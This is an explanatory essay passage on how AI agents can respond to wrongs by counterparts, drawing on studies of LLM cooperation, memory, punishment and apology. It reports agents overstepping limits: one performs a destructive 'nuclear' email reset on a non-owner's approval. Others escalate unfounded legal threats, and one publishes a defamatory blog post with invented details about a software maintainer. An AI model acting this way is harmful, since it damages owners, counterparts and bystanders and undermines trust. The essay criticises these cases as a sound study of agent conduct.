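GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell early, from 84.9% when it saw three rounds to 36.2% when it saw five. Other declines were slight. Liu and colleagues count a combination as cursed unless cooperation stayed at 95% or above, so the 18 cursed combinations include Mistral-7B in the Trust Game, where cooperation dropped by three points.

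They call the other ten combinations immune, but that word can mislead, because five models cooperated in practically every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and so had almost no defections to remember. Their results show that a long record of good conduct does no harm, but not that these models would forgive a long record of wrongs. In other games, most of them didn't. With 80 rounds in view in each game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 100% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 7.3% in the Trust Game.

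As the history grew, words about trust and mutual benefit became rarer in the models' written reasoning, while words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, the cooperative words fell by 57%. The reasoning focused less on what cooperation could still gain, but didn't sound much more suspicious. With two rounds in view, Gemma reasoned that switching to cooperation might break a run of defections. With 80 in view, it reasoned that its counterpart kept defecting and that there was no reason to change.

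Liu and colleagues also paired an agent that saw two rounds with one that saw 80. In the Trust Game, the Llama 4 Scout agent with the short memory cooperated 32.3% of the time and its long-memory partner 4.2%. The pair cooperated less than two short-memory agents did and more than two long-memory ones. Liu and colleagues treat the short memory as a kind of forgiveness, and it helped keep some cooperation going. But the short-memory agent also cooperated far more often than its partner did, and its principal would have borne the loss.

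### Replacing the history

A long prompt can confuse a model whatever it contains, so the decline might have come from length alone. To check, Liu and colleagues kept the Trust Game history at 80 rounds and replaced all except the most recent rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 40 real, 40 invented | 2 real, 78 invented | Only 2 rounds shown, both real |
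|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9% | 31.6% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.2% | 11.6% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.5% | 10.6% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 28.5% | 45.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 13.5% | 36.3% | 28.7% |

Cooperation recovered even though the prompt was as long as before, so the earlier drop was mostly due to the content of the history. The recovery was strong for three models and modest for the other two, and it had largely disappeared when half of the history was real.

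In the last column, which comes from the main experiment, every model cooperated more with two real rounds and 78 invented good ones than with two real rounds alone. The paper doesn't dwell on this result, but it means that hiding old defections explains only part of the recovery. The models also responded to evidence that cooperation had worked before.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, the researchers showed models an invented history that mixed full cooperation with full defection. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3.1% of the time after the mixed history and 41.8% after the purely cooperative one. The two Llama models cooperated almost every time after either history. Some models can be shown past defections without copying them, at least in some games.

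### Less reasoning, or different reasoning

Telling the models to answer without reasoning first often reduced the decline. When it could see 80 past rounds, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time in the Trust Game without written reasoning and 6.9% with it. For Qwen in the Traveler's Dilemma, the figures were 85.2% and 8.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model list past defections, which then make another defection easier to justify.

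These are the most dramatic cases, because the researchers chose the game in which reasoning hurt each model most. GPT-OSS-20B still fell to 25.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma without reasoning. Gemma showed the opposite effect in the Public Goods Game, cooperating 53.0% of the time with reasoning and never without it. Removing the reasoning seems to make some models stick to one move, whether or not it is cooperative. It would also be a poor remedy for an agent with a grievance, which has to reason to find out what happened.

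The researchers then tried to change how a model reasons. They collected reasoning from six models playing the Public Goods Game and had another model score how much that reasoning focused on the future. After further filtering, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 of the most forward-looking examples, chosen for their reasoning regardless of which move followed.

| Game, with 80 rounds in view | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
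|---|---|---|
| Public Goods Game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85.3% | 100% |
| Trust Game | 34.8% | 100% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |

The gains carried over to three games outside the training data, and the model's scores on general tests of maths, knowledge and coding hardly changed. Results in the Traveler's Dilemma were less stable than the table suggests, with between 12% and 25% of runs still collapsing into defection at some history lengths.

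About 98% of the forward-looking examples ended in cooperation, so it is unclear whether the model learned to value the future or simply to cooperate. The transfer to games with different labels for the moves makes rote copying less likely, but a general habit of cooperating would transfer just as well. The researchers tested the tuned model only with copies of itself, where unconditional cooperation gets a perfect score. They don't report how it plays against a constant defector or an extortioner. If it cooperates with those, the fine-tuning has replaced one fault with another. Liu and colleagues present the fine-tuning as a way to probe the cause of the decline rather than as a solution.

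All seven models are open and fairly small by current standards, so the study doesn't show that frontier models have the same weakness. But it is a reason for developers to check for it before giving an agent its entire history with a counterpart.

### Storing past wrongs

Deleting old records would be a mistake. The DeepSeek model that saw only ten rounds couldn't tell that its opponent had stopped cooperating only after the model itself defected. An agent also needs a long record to notice an extortioner, because each defection looks like an accident on its own. And a human or arbitrator can't settle a dispute without evidence.

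An agent would do better to keep two records. One is the full log, stored where neither party can alter it, which the agent searches when it has a question. The other is a short, accurate account of the relationship, and only this account is in the agent's context when it chooses its next move.

| Record | Full log | Context for the next move |
|---|---|---|
| Original files, messages, versions and timestamps | Keep | Leave out unless the agent is investigating |
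| The last few dealings | Keep | Include |
| Wrongs that are still unresolved | Keep | Include in one line each, with the cause if known |
| Wrongs that the parties have settled | Keep | Leave out, but include any terms still in force |
| Accidents with a confirmed cause | Keep | Include only in the total |
| Totals of cooperation and defection by both sides, and of who gained | Keep | Include |
| The agent's past accusations, guesses and angry messages | Keep, marked as opinion | Leave out |

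The account for Alice's agent might record that Bob's agent has made 140 changes to shared files and kept to the agreement in 137. Two of the other three were made from old copies, and the third is unexplained. Alice's agent has also overwritten Bob's work twice. That takes three sentences, whereas a log of the same events might fill the context with every deleted line and complaint.

The totals should cover good conduct as well as bad, because the models responded strongly to a record of cooperation. But the record has to be true. Invented cooperation worked in the experiment because it deceived the models, and the same deception would leave a real agent defenceless against an exploiter. If a counterpart keeps defecting, an honest summary will show that, and the agent should respond accordingly.

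An ordinary program should do the counting where it can. If the agent writes its own summary, it may leave out its own defections or turn a suspicion into a fact, and the next copy of the agent will inherit the mistake. The program can also alert the agent to patterns that no single incident would reveal, such as a run of accidents that all benefit the same side.

The agent should go back to the full log after a new defection, before an unusually high-stakes dealing, and when it refers a dispute to someone else. It could do this in a separate session, or have another agent do it, and bring back only the finding. That way, it can establish the facts without having every past wrong in view when it decides what to do next.

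This design is an inference from the experiments, and Liu and colleagues leave selective forgetting and summaries to future work. A developer can test it easily by giving a model the same history in two forms, a full log and a summary, and comparing its next moves against an honest counterpart and an exploiter. The summary should make the model more forgiving towards the honest counterpart without making it easier to exploit.

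## Limit the strength of the response

An agent can use a rule such as generous tit-for-tat to decide whether to respond to a wrong. It still has to decide how strongly to respond, because it has many more options than a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, Alice's agent could respond to its missing fix by asking Bob's agent a question or by locking Bob's agent out of the codebase.

It makes sense for an agent to default to the mildest response likely to work, and to decide in advance what would justify a stronger one. Otherwise it has to set its limits during a dispute, when it may already have misjudged the other agent.

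### A ladder of responses

| Response | Cost to the agent's principal | Reversibility | What should trigger the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what happened | A message and a short wait | Nothing to reverse | No answer, an answer that conflicts with the record, or a clear breach of the agreement |
| Object, and name a remedy | Some goodwill, if the agent is mistaken | A correction undoes most of the harm | The counterpart refuses the remedy or repeats the wrong |
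| Withhold the matching benefit | Whatever the principal gained from that part of the exchange | The agent can resume at the next dealing | The wrongs continue, or the losses are too large to risk another |
| Add safeguards | Time or money for checks, backups or spare stock | The agent can usually remove them within days | Losses get past the safeguards, or the safeguards cost more than the dealings are worth |
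| Stop dealing | The value of the relationship, minus that of the best alternative | A pause is easy to reverse, but ending a contract may not be | The agent can't leave, or its principal still has a claim |
| Refer the dispute | Somebody's time, and a delay | The agent may be able to withdraw the referral, but a ruling can be final | None |

The matching benefit is whatever the agent was providing in return for what it didn't get. Withholding that benefit limits the strength of the response, because the agent can't withhold more than it was providing.

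An agent doesn't have to take the steps one at a time. A safeguard that affects only its own work, such as a backup, harms nobody, so the agent can add one at any point. It should immediately refer any dispute it has no authority to decide. If it faces serious and permanent harm, it should pause its dealings with the other agent and refer the dispute at the same time. It should also return to milder steps when the other agent behaves well, and say beforehand how much good conduct that will take.

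An agent in a dispute should not delete a counterpart's work, disable its account or lie to it, because the agent may be unable to repair the damage if it later learns that it was mistaken.

### Two late deliveries

Suppose a bicycle repair shop's agent orders $1,000 of parts every week from a supplier's agent. It pays when it orders, which earns a $10 discount, and the supplier has promised delivery within three days. After eight weeks of on-time deliveries, one arrives two days late. The shop loses about $60 for each day repairs are delayed, so the late delivery costs it about $120.

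The shop's agent asks what happened. The supplier's agent says that a closed road delayed the truck, and the carrier's tracking record confirms it. The shop's agent notes the cause and takes no further action.

The next delivery is three days late, which costs the shop $180, and the supplier's agent gives no reason. This time the shop's agent objects, stops paying in advance, and tells the supplier's agent that it will resume after two punctual deliveries. The shop loses its weekly $10 discount, and the supplier waits a few days longer for its money. Both costs are small compared with $180, and the shop's agent can reverse the change with its next order.

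The agent then considers how to protect the shop. Two of the last ten deliveries were late, at an average cost of $150, so it might expect delays to cost about $30 a week. Keeping three days' worth of spare parts would cost $15 a week, saving the shop $15 a week overall. Another supplier is always punctual but charges $80 a week more, so switching would leave the shop $50 a week worse off than putting up with the delays. Even if every delivery came late, spare parts would be cheaper than switching as long as no delay lasted more than three days.

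So the agent orders the spare parts. It advises the shop's owner to consider switching suppliers if a delay outlasts the spare stock or the supplier's agent turns out to have lied.

The owner may still have a claim for the $180. The agent shouldn't drop that claim to restore good relations, and it shouldn't refuse to pay for a $1,000 delivery to force the supplier to settle it.

### What each response is for

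A response can protect the principal by reducing the loss from another wrong, as the spare parts do. It can deter the counterpart by giving it a reason to behave, as the change in payment does. It can also seek compensation, such as a $180 credit, for a past loss. Punishment for its own sake does none of this and makes the wrongdoer suffer only because it supposedly deserves to.

Protection, deterrence and compensation can all make back the money they cost the principal. Four weeks without the discount would cost the shop $40. If that makes the supplier reliable, the shop can stop keeping spare parts and recover the money within three weeks. If the supplier would have improved anyway, or never will, the shop has wasted $40. The agent can estimate the likely benefit, though it may get the estimate wrong.

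Punishment for its own sake uses the principal's resources without benefiting the principal, so an agent should not pursue it unless the principal asks. A principal might want it anyway, since some people think that wrongdoers should suffer even when nobody gains from it. Punishing an agent is also an odd form of justice, because the loss falls on that agent's principal.

An agent can check its motives by imagining that its counterpart is about to shut down, nobody else will hear about the response, and the agent can't recover any of its loss. If the agent would still want to respond, it wants to punish the counterpart.

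People who punish cheats at their own expense may deter them from cheating others later. A principal who depends on a healthy marketplace may be willing to pay for this deterrence, but the agent shouldn't spend its principal's money on it without approval. Reporting the cheat to the marketplace is usually cheaper.

### Evidence on punishment

Withholding cooperation after a defection may serve a player better than giving up points to hurt the other player. *Winners Don't Punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a third option, to spend 1 point to make the other player lose 4. People cooperated more when they had this option, but they didn't earn more on average. The highest earners tended not to punish and usually met defection with defection, much as tit-for-tat does. This is a correlation, and bad luck could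 explain some of it, because a player who meets more defectors has more reason to punish and fewer chances to earn.

Punishment can have better results over a longer period. In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008), groups contributed to a shared pot over 50 rounds, and groups that could punish earned more than groups that couldn't. Once people believe a threat, nobody has to carry it out often. An agent that rarely meets the same counterpart again will bear the losses from punishing without getting much of this benefit.

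Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. One feature of the lasting ones was graduated sanctions, meaning small penalties for first or minor offences and larger ones for serious or repeated offences. This supports starting with a mild response. But the members of these communities had agreed on rules and knew who could enforce them, which isn't the case when an agent invents a penalty by itself.

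### One uncooperative agent among four

Agents that share a resource may not have time for many warnings. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which four agents share a resource such as a fishery. The agents talk and then decide how much to take in each round. The run ends after 12 rounds, or when they exhaust the resource.

The researchers made one of the four agents uncooperative in one of six ways: greed, deception, threats, punishment, seizing an early advantage or panic buying. Claude Sonnet 4.5 planned that agent's behaviour for all 12 rounds and revised the plan after each one. Human reviewers recognised the intended behaviour in 29 of 30 sample runs.

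| Model | Average rounds survived, all four cooperative | Average rounds survived, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The second column averages over the six behaviours. Cooperative agents kept the resource perfectly stable only when they ran on one of the two GPT models, though Kulshreshtha and colleagues report this result without that qualification. Agents running Mistral 7B used up the resource in the first round with or without a troublemaker.

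In the fishing runs with GPT-4.1-mini, greedy agents and agents that seized an early advantage did the fastest damage. The punishing agent did the least, because it cooperated until another agent took too much. But in the researchers' sample plan for this agent, its response is disproportionate. It spends six rounds warning the others that if anyone takes more than 8 units, it will take 40 in every later round. In the seventh round, another agent takes 15. The punisher takes 40 in that round and in each of the next five, and announces that there will be no forgiveness.

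The offender went 7 units over the limit. The punisher would go over by a total of 192, about 27 times as much, and two innocent agents depend on the same fish. The punisher might not reach that total. In the sample plan for a greedy agent, the resource runs out after that agent has taken 145 units, so the punisher would probably empty the fishery it was defending. A model instructed to design uncooperative behaviour wrote the punishment plan, so the plan isn't evidence of how agents punish when left to themselves.

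A cap on each agent's catch would have prevented the offence without harming anyone. If a resource can collapse within six rounds, the agents that depend on it need such safeguards before the first offence, because two rounds of questions and objections could use up a third of their time. They also can't count on spotting every offender. In the conference version of the study, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2026) found that defences based on language models caught some uncooperative behaviours and largely missed others.

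### What an agent may do without asking

A grievance usually belongs to the principal, which limits what the agent can do about it without being asked. The agent can admit facts, including its own mistakes, but it shouldn't give up its principal's claims. It can let small losses go if the principal has set a limit. For example, the repair shop's owner might tell the agent to absorb any delay that costs less than $150 and report the rest. The agent would then absorb the first late delivery and report the second.

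If the counterpart ignores a threat, the agent must either harm its principal by carrying it out or show that its principal makes empty threats. It should therefore threaten only consequences that it already has permission to impose, such as paying only on delivery.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, requires an agent to work within a scope agreed with its user. The scope covers which goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it has to stop and ask. The agent can't step outside the scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. It should also prefer actions that are easy to reverse and that cause little disruption to anyone, including people who aren't its users, such as Bob.

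OpenAI also tells its models not to adopt the goal of "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", which seems to rule out punishing a cheat for the sake of justice. When a user is having trouble with a peer, the model can offer advice, but "in no circumstances should it go off and autonomously message the peer". If Alice's agent asks Bob's agent about a file they are both editing, that is probably part of the job Alice assigned, but complaining in her name is closer to what OpenAI forbids. Alice can remove the doubt by stating in the scope whether her agent may complain for her. These passages come from the October 2025 version, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no changes to them in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates.

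The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should be courteous to agents that aren't its principals "if they maintain basic courtesy also". It doesn't have to follow their instructions, and it can treat them with suspicion once it becomes clear that they are being "adversarial or behaving with ill intent". When it negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the people on the other side without representing their interests.

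This leaves Claude room to protect itself, but much depends on what counts as clear. The Claude agents with contradictory orders were convinced that the others were obstructing them on purpose, so they would have thought the condition was met. Suspicion is a good reason to add safeguards or ask for proof, but it isn't enough to justify an attack.

An agent can also ask permission from the wrong person. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports on two weeks in February 2026 when twenty researchers tried to make agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts and broad control of their own virtual machines. One agent, Ash, had agreed to keep a password secret for Natalie, a researcher who wasn't its owner. Natalie then asked it to delete the email containing the secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When Natalie kept pressing, Ash suggested resetting its whole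 email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option. It got Natalie's approval, checked again and did the reset. Ash's owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand, and the email was still in the online mailbox.

Nobody had wronged Ash, so this wasn't retaliation. The researchers had also ignored the security advice for the software, which isn't meant for agents that strangers can talk to. But an agent with a grievance could easily make the same mistakes. Ash did pause before a destructive step, but it sought approval from the person who wanted it instead of the owner who would be harmed. As Shapira and colleagues point out, it could have just asked Natalie to change the password.

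Ash later wrote about the incident on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for deleting Natalie's password without authorization, which it called credential theft. But Natalie had asked for the deletion, and the email had survived. The accuser had lost nothing and did not represent anyone who had.

### Deterrence without sabotage

Some would argue that these limits make agents easy victims. A counterpart has less to fear from cheating an agent if it knows the agent will never hurt it. If one company's agents are known for their restraint, cheats may seek them out.

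The usual reply is that an agent can penalize a cheat without sabotage. A cheat that loses a customer or has to pay compensation has good reason to behave. Experiments with people support the claim about losing customers. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) found that cooperation held up when players could often cut ties and form new ones, and declined when they could rarely or never change partners.

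Leaving deters a cheat only if the cheat is worse off afterwards. With the usual payoffs, a cheat gains 2 points once. Say its victim then leaves, and it earns an average of L points a round from whatever it does next. Cheating doesn't pay when the chance of another round, w, satisfies

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − L) = 2/(5 − L).

If the cheat then earns only 1 point a round, w has to be at least one half, the same as for grim trigger. If it earns 2.5, w must be at least 0.8, so the two must expect at least five dealings. If it can quickly find new partners and earn 3 points or more, the threat of leaving won't deter it, however long the relationship. A cheat that returns to a large market under a new name may be in this position. A marketplace could solve the problem by requiring a deposit worth more than 2 points, which a cheat would forfeit, so that cheating would earn less than cooperating even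 in a single dealing.

Sometimes an agent can't leave, or leaving doesn't help. Alice's agent has to work in the same files as Bob's, and an agent that stops fishing leaves more fish for a neighbour that takes too many. The agent can refer the dispute instead, but referral is slow, and small wrongs may not be worth anyone's time. A cheat that takes $5 from each of a thousand buyers can keep going because no single buyer will pay for a hearing. A program that adds up small losses and refers them together would help.

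People can overreact too. In *Agents of Chaos*, an owner panicked and took down an agent that seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange with another. It later turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going.

The response is therefore weak when a cheat can easily replace its victims, when the victim can't leave, or when each wrong is too small to refer. Sabotage doesn't solve most of these problems. A counterpart that returns under a new name with no memory learns nothing from it, and in a shared fishery it can destroy what everyone depends on. Sabotage might deter a known counterpart that has something to lose, but withdrawal or referral usually works against such a counterpart too, and does much less harm if the agent is mistaken.

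In some cases, an agent still can't leave, has nobody to refer the dispute to, and keeps losing after withholding everything it was giving. It should then tell its principal that it can't protect them, so the principal can decide whether the work is worth the losses.

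## Word the complaint and repair the relationship

Asking what happened and objecting are the mildest responses to a wrong, but an agent can start a second dispute by wording them badly. Once two agents have settled the facts, they may still have to work together, and their relationship usually needs some repair first.

### Two complaints that went wrong

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business. The agents ordered stock by email from suppliers, and another model wrote the suppliers' replies. In one run, an agent running Claude 3.5 Haiku placed an order, checked its storage once before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing.

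The goods did arrive, but the agent never checked again. It emailed the supplier every day and cut the time it allowed before legal action from 30 days to one second. In one email it demanded $30,926.50: a $272.50 refund, $154 for 77 days of fees, and $30,500 for the destruction of a business that had started with $500. It later told its sub-agent to prepare a "thermonuclear" small claims case and a press campaign. The sub-agent's job was to stock the machine, so it could have put the delivered goods on sale.

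Stronger models in the study made the same mistake about deliveries. They assumed that an order had arrived by the morning of the expected date, when it could come later that day. Waiting for the delivery notice or checking the storage again would have solved the problem. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent declared its business closed and then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. These models are now very old, and current agents may behave differently, but it is still worth guarding against a pattern in which an agent's demands keep growing although it has learned nothing new.

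In the second case, the counterpart was a human, Scott Shambaugh, who volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library. In February 2026 he closed a request from an agent called MJ Rathbun to contribute a small speed improvement. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to take part in any new contribution. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners to learn on.

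The agent looked up Shambaugh's past work and personal information, then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, it listed "Fight back" among the lessons it had learned. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally from people who had followed a direct link to its blog. The maintainers later decided that the speed improvement wasn't worth having.

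No outsider knows for certain how much of this the agent did by itself. Its operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. The file that defined the agent's personality included the instruction "Don't stand down". Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without its operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

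Whoever was responsible, the post was a poor complaint. The agent published a theory about Shambaugh's feelings, which he had no way to disprove, when it could have checked the project's policy. It could also have asked him, in the thread where he closed the request, whether the project would accept the change once a human had reviewed and taken responsibility for it.

The agent later apologised in the thread and on its blog. But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept sending code to other projects.

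### How tone affects a dispute

Among people, anger tends to make disputes harder to settle. *The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution* (Friedman, Anderson and colleagues, 2004) examined disputes that had gone to online mediation. Expressions of anger lowered the settlement rate, partly because they drew angry replies. The complainant's anger didn't hinder a settlement when the accused side was especially vulnerable, but this is a weak argument for anger, since it shows only that anger sometimes does no harm.

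*Sticks and Stones* (Brett, Olekalns and colleagues, 2007) looked at the wording of 386 disputes between eBay buyers and sellers. Settlement was less likely when someone expressed negative emotions or gave orders, and more likely when someone explained what had caused the problem. The researchers relate this to "face", the self-image that people try to protect in front of others. The people who read a software agent's messages have face to protect, even if the agent does not. Language models also learned to write from people, so an agent may well answer hostility with hostility.

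In *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label the emotions in disputes, then used the labels to predict what those emotions led to. They confirmed that anger plays a role in escalation and found that other emotions, such as compassion, also matter.

Politeness is less clearly useful. *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (2021) examined the first messages in 10,000 disputes with private sellers, and how politeness changed as disputes went on. Buyers who used fewer politeness strategies did better, while most of the sellers' politeness strategies had no significant connection with the result. Buyers with strong cases may feel less need to be polite, so the finding doesn't prove that politeness loses disputes. It also concerns who won, whereas the studies of anger concern whether the two sides settled. An agent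 can probably leave out compliments and thanks, as long as it also avoids insults.

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested how mediation affects a dispute already under way. Each of 164 people played a seller arguing over a basketball jersey with a buyer played by GPT-4o. The buyer wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none.

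The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of the points where it could have stepped in, compared with 7% for the humans. Its suggestions were also more concrete. For example, it proposed either a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey, or a partial refund if the buyer kept it and both sides updated their reviews. One human mediator just told both sides that they would have to compromise.

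Another model rated the sellers' negative emotion on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings averaged 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages and 0.18 after them, while the human mediators' messages made no significant difference. But the experiment doesn't show that the trade-offs calmed the sellers, or that calmer sellers reached more agreements. Disputes collapsed 47% of the time with the AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator, and those differences could easily be chance. The mediators could also see how much each side cared about each issue, which an agent writing its own complaint usually can't.

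In one of the failed disputes, both sides were willing to exchange the jersey for a full refund. They then argued about who should apologise, and the deal fell through. An agent whose principal wants money back shouldn't hold out for an admission of guilt as well.

### The parts of a complaint

A good complaint still makes sense if the agent turns out to be wrong about what happened. It has six parts:

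| Part | What to include | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observed | The result, with a time and an order or version number | Guesses about motives |
| What the two sides agreed | The promise or rule, and where to find it | Rules that the counterpart never accepted |
| The effect | The principal's actual loss | Losses that might follow, or that have other causes |
| A question | Something that the counterpart can answer with evidence | Accusations with a question mark at the end |
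| A specific request | A remedy that the counterpart can provide, with an alternative if there is one | Demands for a confession |
| A deadline | Enough time to check the facts, and what the agent will do afterwards | Threats that the principal hasn't approved |

The Haiku agent headed one of its emails "FINAL 1-SECOND NOTICE: COMPLETE FINANCIAL RESTORATION OR TOTAL LEGAL DESTRUCTION". If it had looked in its storage again, it would have had nothing to complain about. If the goods really had been missing, it could have written this instead (the dates and times are invented):

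> Subject: Our $272.50 order, due 14 May
>
> Your confirmation gave 14 May as the arrival date. I checked our storage at 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. that day, and the goods weren't there. Our machine is almost empty, and we have already paid. Could you ask the carrier whether it has delivered the order, and send me its record? If the goods are still on their way, please give me a new date. If the carrier has lost them, please send replacements or a refund. If I haven't heard from you by 5 p.m. on 16 May, I'll pass this to the owner, who will decide what to do about the payment.

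The supplier can answer this complaint whether the goods are late, lost or already in the storage room. If they are in the storage room, the agent has made a small mistake but hasn't accused anyone of theft. The deadline allows two days because a carrier needs time to search a warehouse. If the deadline passes, the agent should do what it said it would do. If it sends the same complaint again with a shorter deadline, the supplier will learn that it can ignore the agent's deadlines.

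Sometimes there is no agreement to cite. If nobody had reserved the login files for Alice's agent, it shouldn't accuse Bob's agent of breaking a rule. It can describe the lost fix and propose a rule for next time.

A developer can put these parts in the agent's instructions, and training can make the tone more habitual. The agent should send the complaint to the counterpart and, if the loss is significant, to its own principal. The principal should decide whether to publish it, because a public accusation is hard to withdraw and can harm a person who did nothing wrong.

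### What four models did after apologising

Once the two sides agree that one of them did wrong, the easiest repair is an apology. Language models are quick to apologise, so *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they behave better afterwards.

Each agent was told how a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had supposedly ended: both agents had cooperated, both had defected, or one had exploited the other. Each then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and picked a reason for its decision from a list. The two agents saw each other's decisions, messages and reasons before choosing their next and final moves.

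The researchers collected 8,640 games played by GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both agents in each game ran the same model. In 480 games, the agents knew only how the latest round had ended. In another 7,680, they also knew how the round before had ended and who had apologised then. In the remaining 480, they could offer compensation.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after they had defected and rarely after they had cooperated, much as a person might expect. When the models could see the earlier round, GPT-5.5 apologised 95 percentage points more often after exploiting its counterpart than after being exploited. The gap was 97 points for Gemini but only 14 for Claude. Mistral was 11 points more likely to apologise after being exploited than after exploiting its counterpart.

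Claude's apologies depended more than the others' on who had apologised before. After exploiting its counterpart, Claude apologised about 70% of the time if both agents had apologised in the earlier round, but 23% of the time if only Claude had. Claude had just done something to apologise for in both cases, though it may make sense for an agent to apologise less when it is the only one apologising.

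Claude also sometimes apologised after both agents had cooperated, but only under the harshest of the three sets of payoffs, in which mutual cooperation gave each agent 5 penalty points instead of 2. Claude may have been expressing regret about the result rather than admitting a wrong.

The next table shows how often each side cooperated after an apology in the games without compensation.

| Model | Apologiser cooperates, after exploiting its counterpart | Counterpart cooperates | Apologiser cooperates, after both defected | Counterpart cooperates |
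|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

An apology from Claude was a fairly good sign that it would cooperate next. After exploiting its counterpart, Claude cooperated 73% of the time if it apologised and 41% if it didn't. But after mutual defection, Mistral cooperated only 49% of the time if it apologised, compared with 94% if it didn't. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised after practically every defection, so their apologies couldn't help a counterpart tell which games would go well, although both models usually did cooperate next.

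The victims of those two models were often too suspicious. Gemini cooperated 99% of the time after apologising for exploiting another agent, but that agent defected in more than half of these games. An agent that knew Gemini's record would have had good reason to accept the apology, but the victims had only the message to judge by.

The stated reasons did not help much either. In some games, an agent that had exploited its counterpart and could see the earlier round gave repairing trust as its reason. Both sides then cooperated in about 74% of these games with Claude and about 23% with Mistral. With Mistral, both sides defected in nearly half of them.

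Some agents didn't seem to know which move was cooperative. The game called defection Option A and cooperation Option B. One Claude agent apologised and proposed that both sides "cooperate with OptionA going forward", after which both defected. The agent may have misread the rules, sent a message that didn't match its choice, or tried to manipulate the other side. Ufeoshi and colleagues don't claim to know which. Whatever the cause, a promise to cooperate is too vague. An agent should name the act it is promising, such as running the shared tests before its next save, so that its counterpart can check.

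### Apologies with compensation

In the last 480 games, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its counterpart's penalty points. None of the models paid anything unless it had defected. These are the results after one agent had exploited the other, with 30 games per model:

| Model | Games with a payment | Average payment | Both cooperated after a payment | Both cooperated after an apology without one |
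|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 points | 29 of 29 | Only one such game |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 points | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 points | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 points | 1 of 30 | No such games |

Across the four models, both sides cooperated after 41 of the 81 payments, but that average doesn't represent any one model. With Gemini, cooperation was much more common in games with a payment. Gemini itself cooperated in all 30 games, while its victim cooperated in all eight games with a payment and only four of the 22 without one. With Claude, cooperation was less common in games with a payment. Mistral paid in all 30 games and cooperated in 18 of them, but its victim cooperated in only one.

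Mistral was also the only model to give compensation after both sides had defected. It did so in all 30 of those games, giving 2 points on average, and both sides then defected again in 21 of them. In the 30 games where its counterpart had exploited it, Mistral always apologised, offered no points in compensation, and then defected.

The Gemini games can't show that compensation wins back a victim's trust, because the agents chose for themselves when to pay. The payoffs and messages varied from game to game, and whatever led Gemini to pay in eight of the games might also have led its counterpart, a copy of the same model, to cooperate. Likewise, paying probably didn't make Claude's agents less cooperative. One of them paid 2 points while recommending Option A, so it may have confused the two moves.

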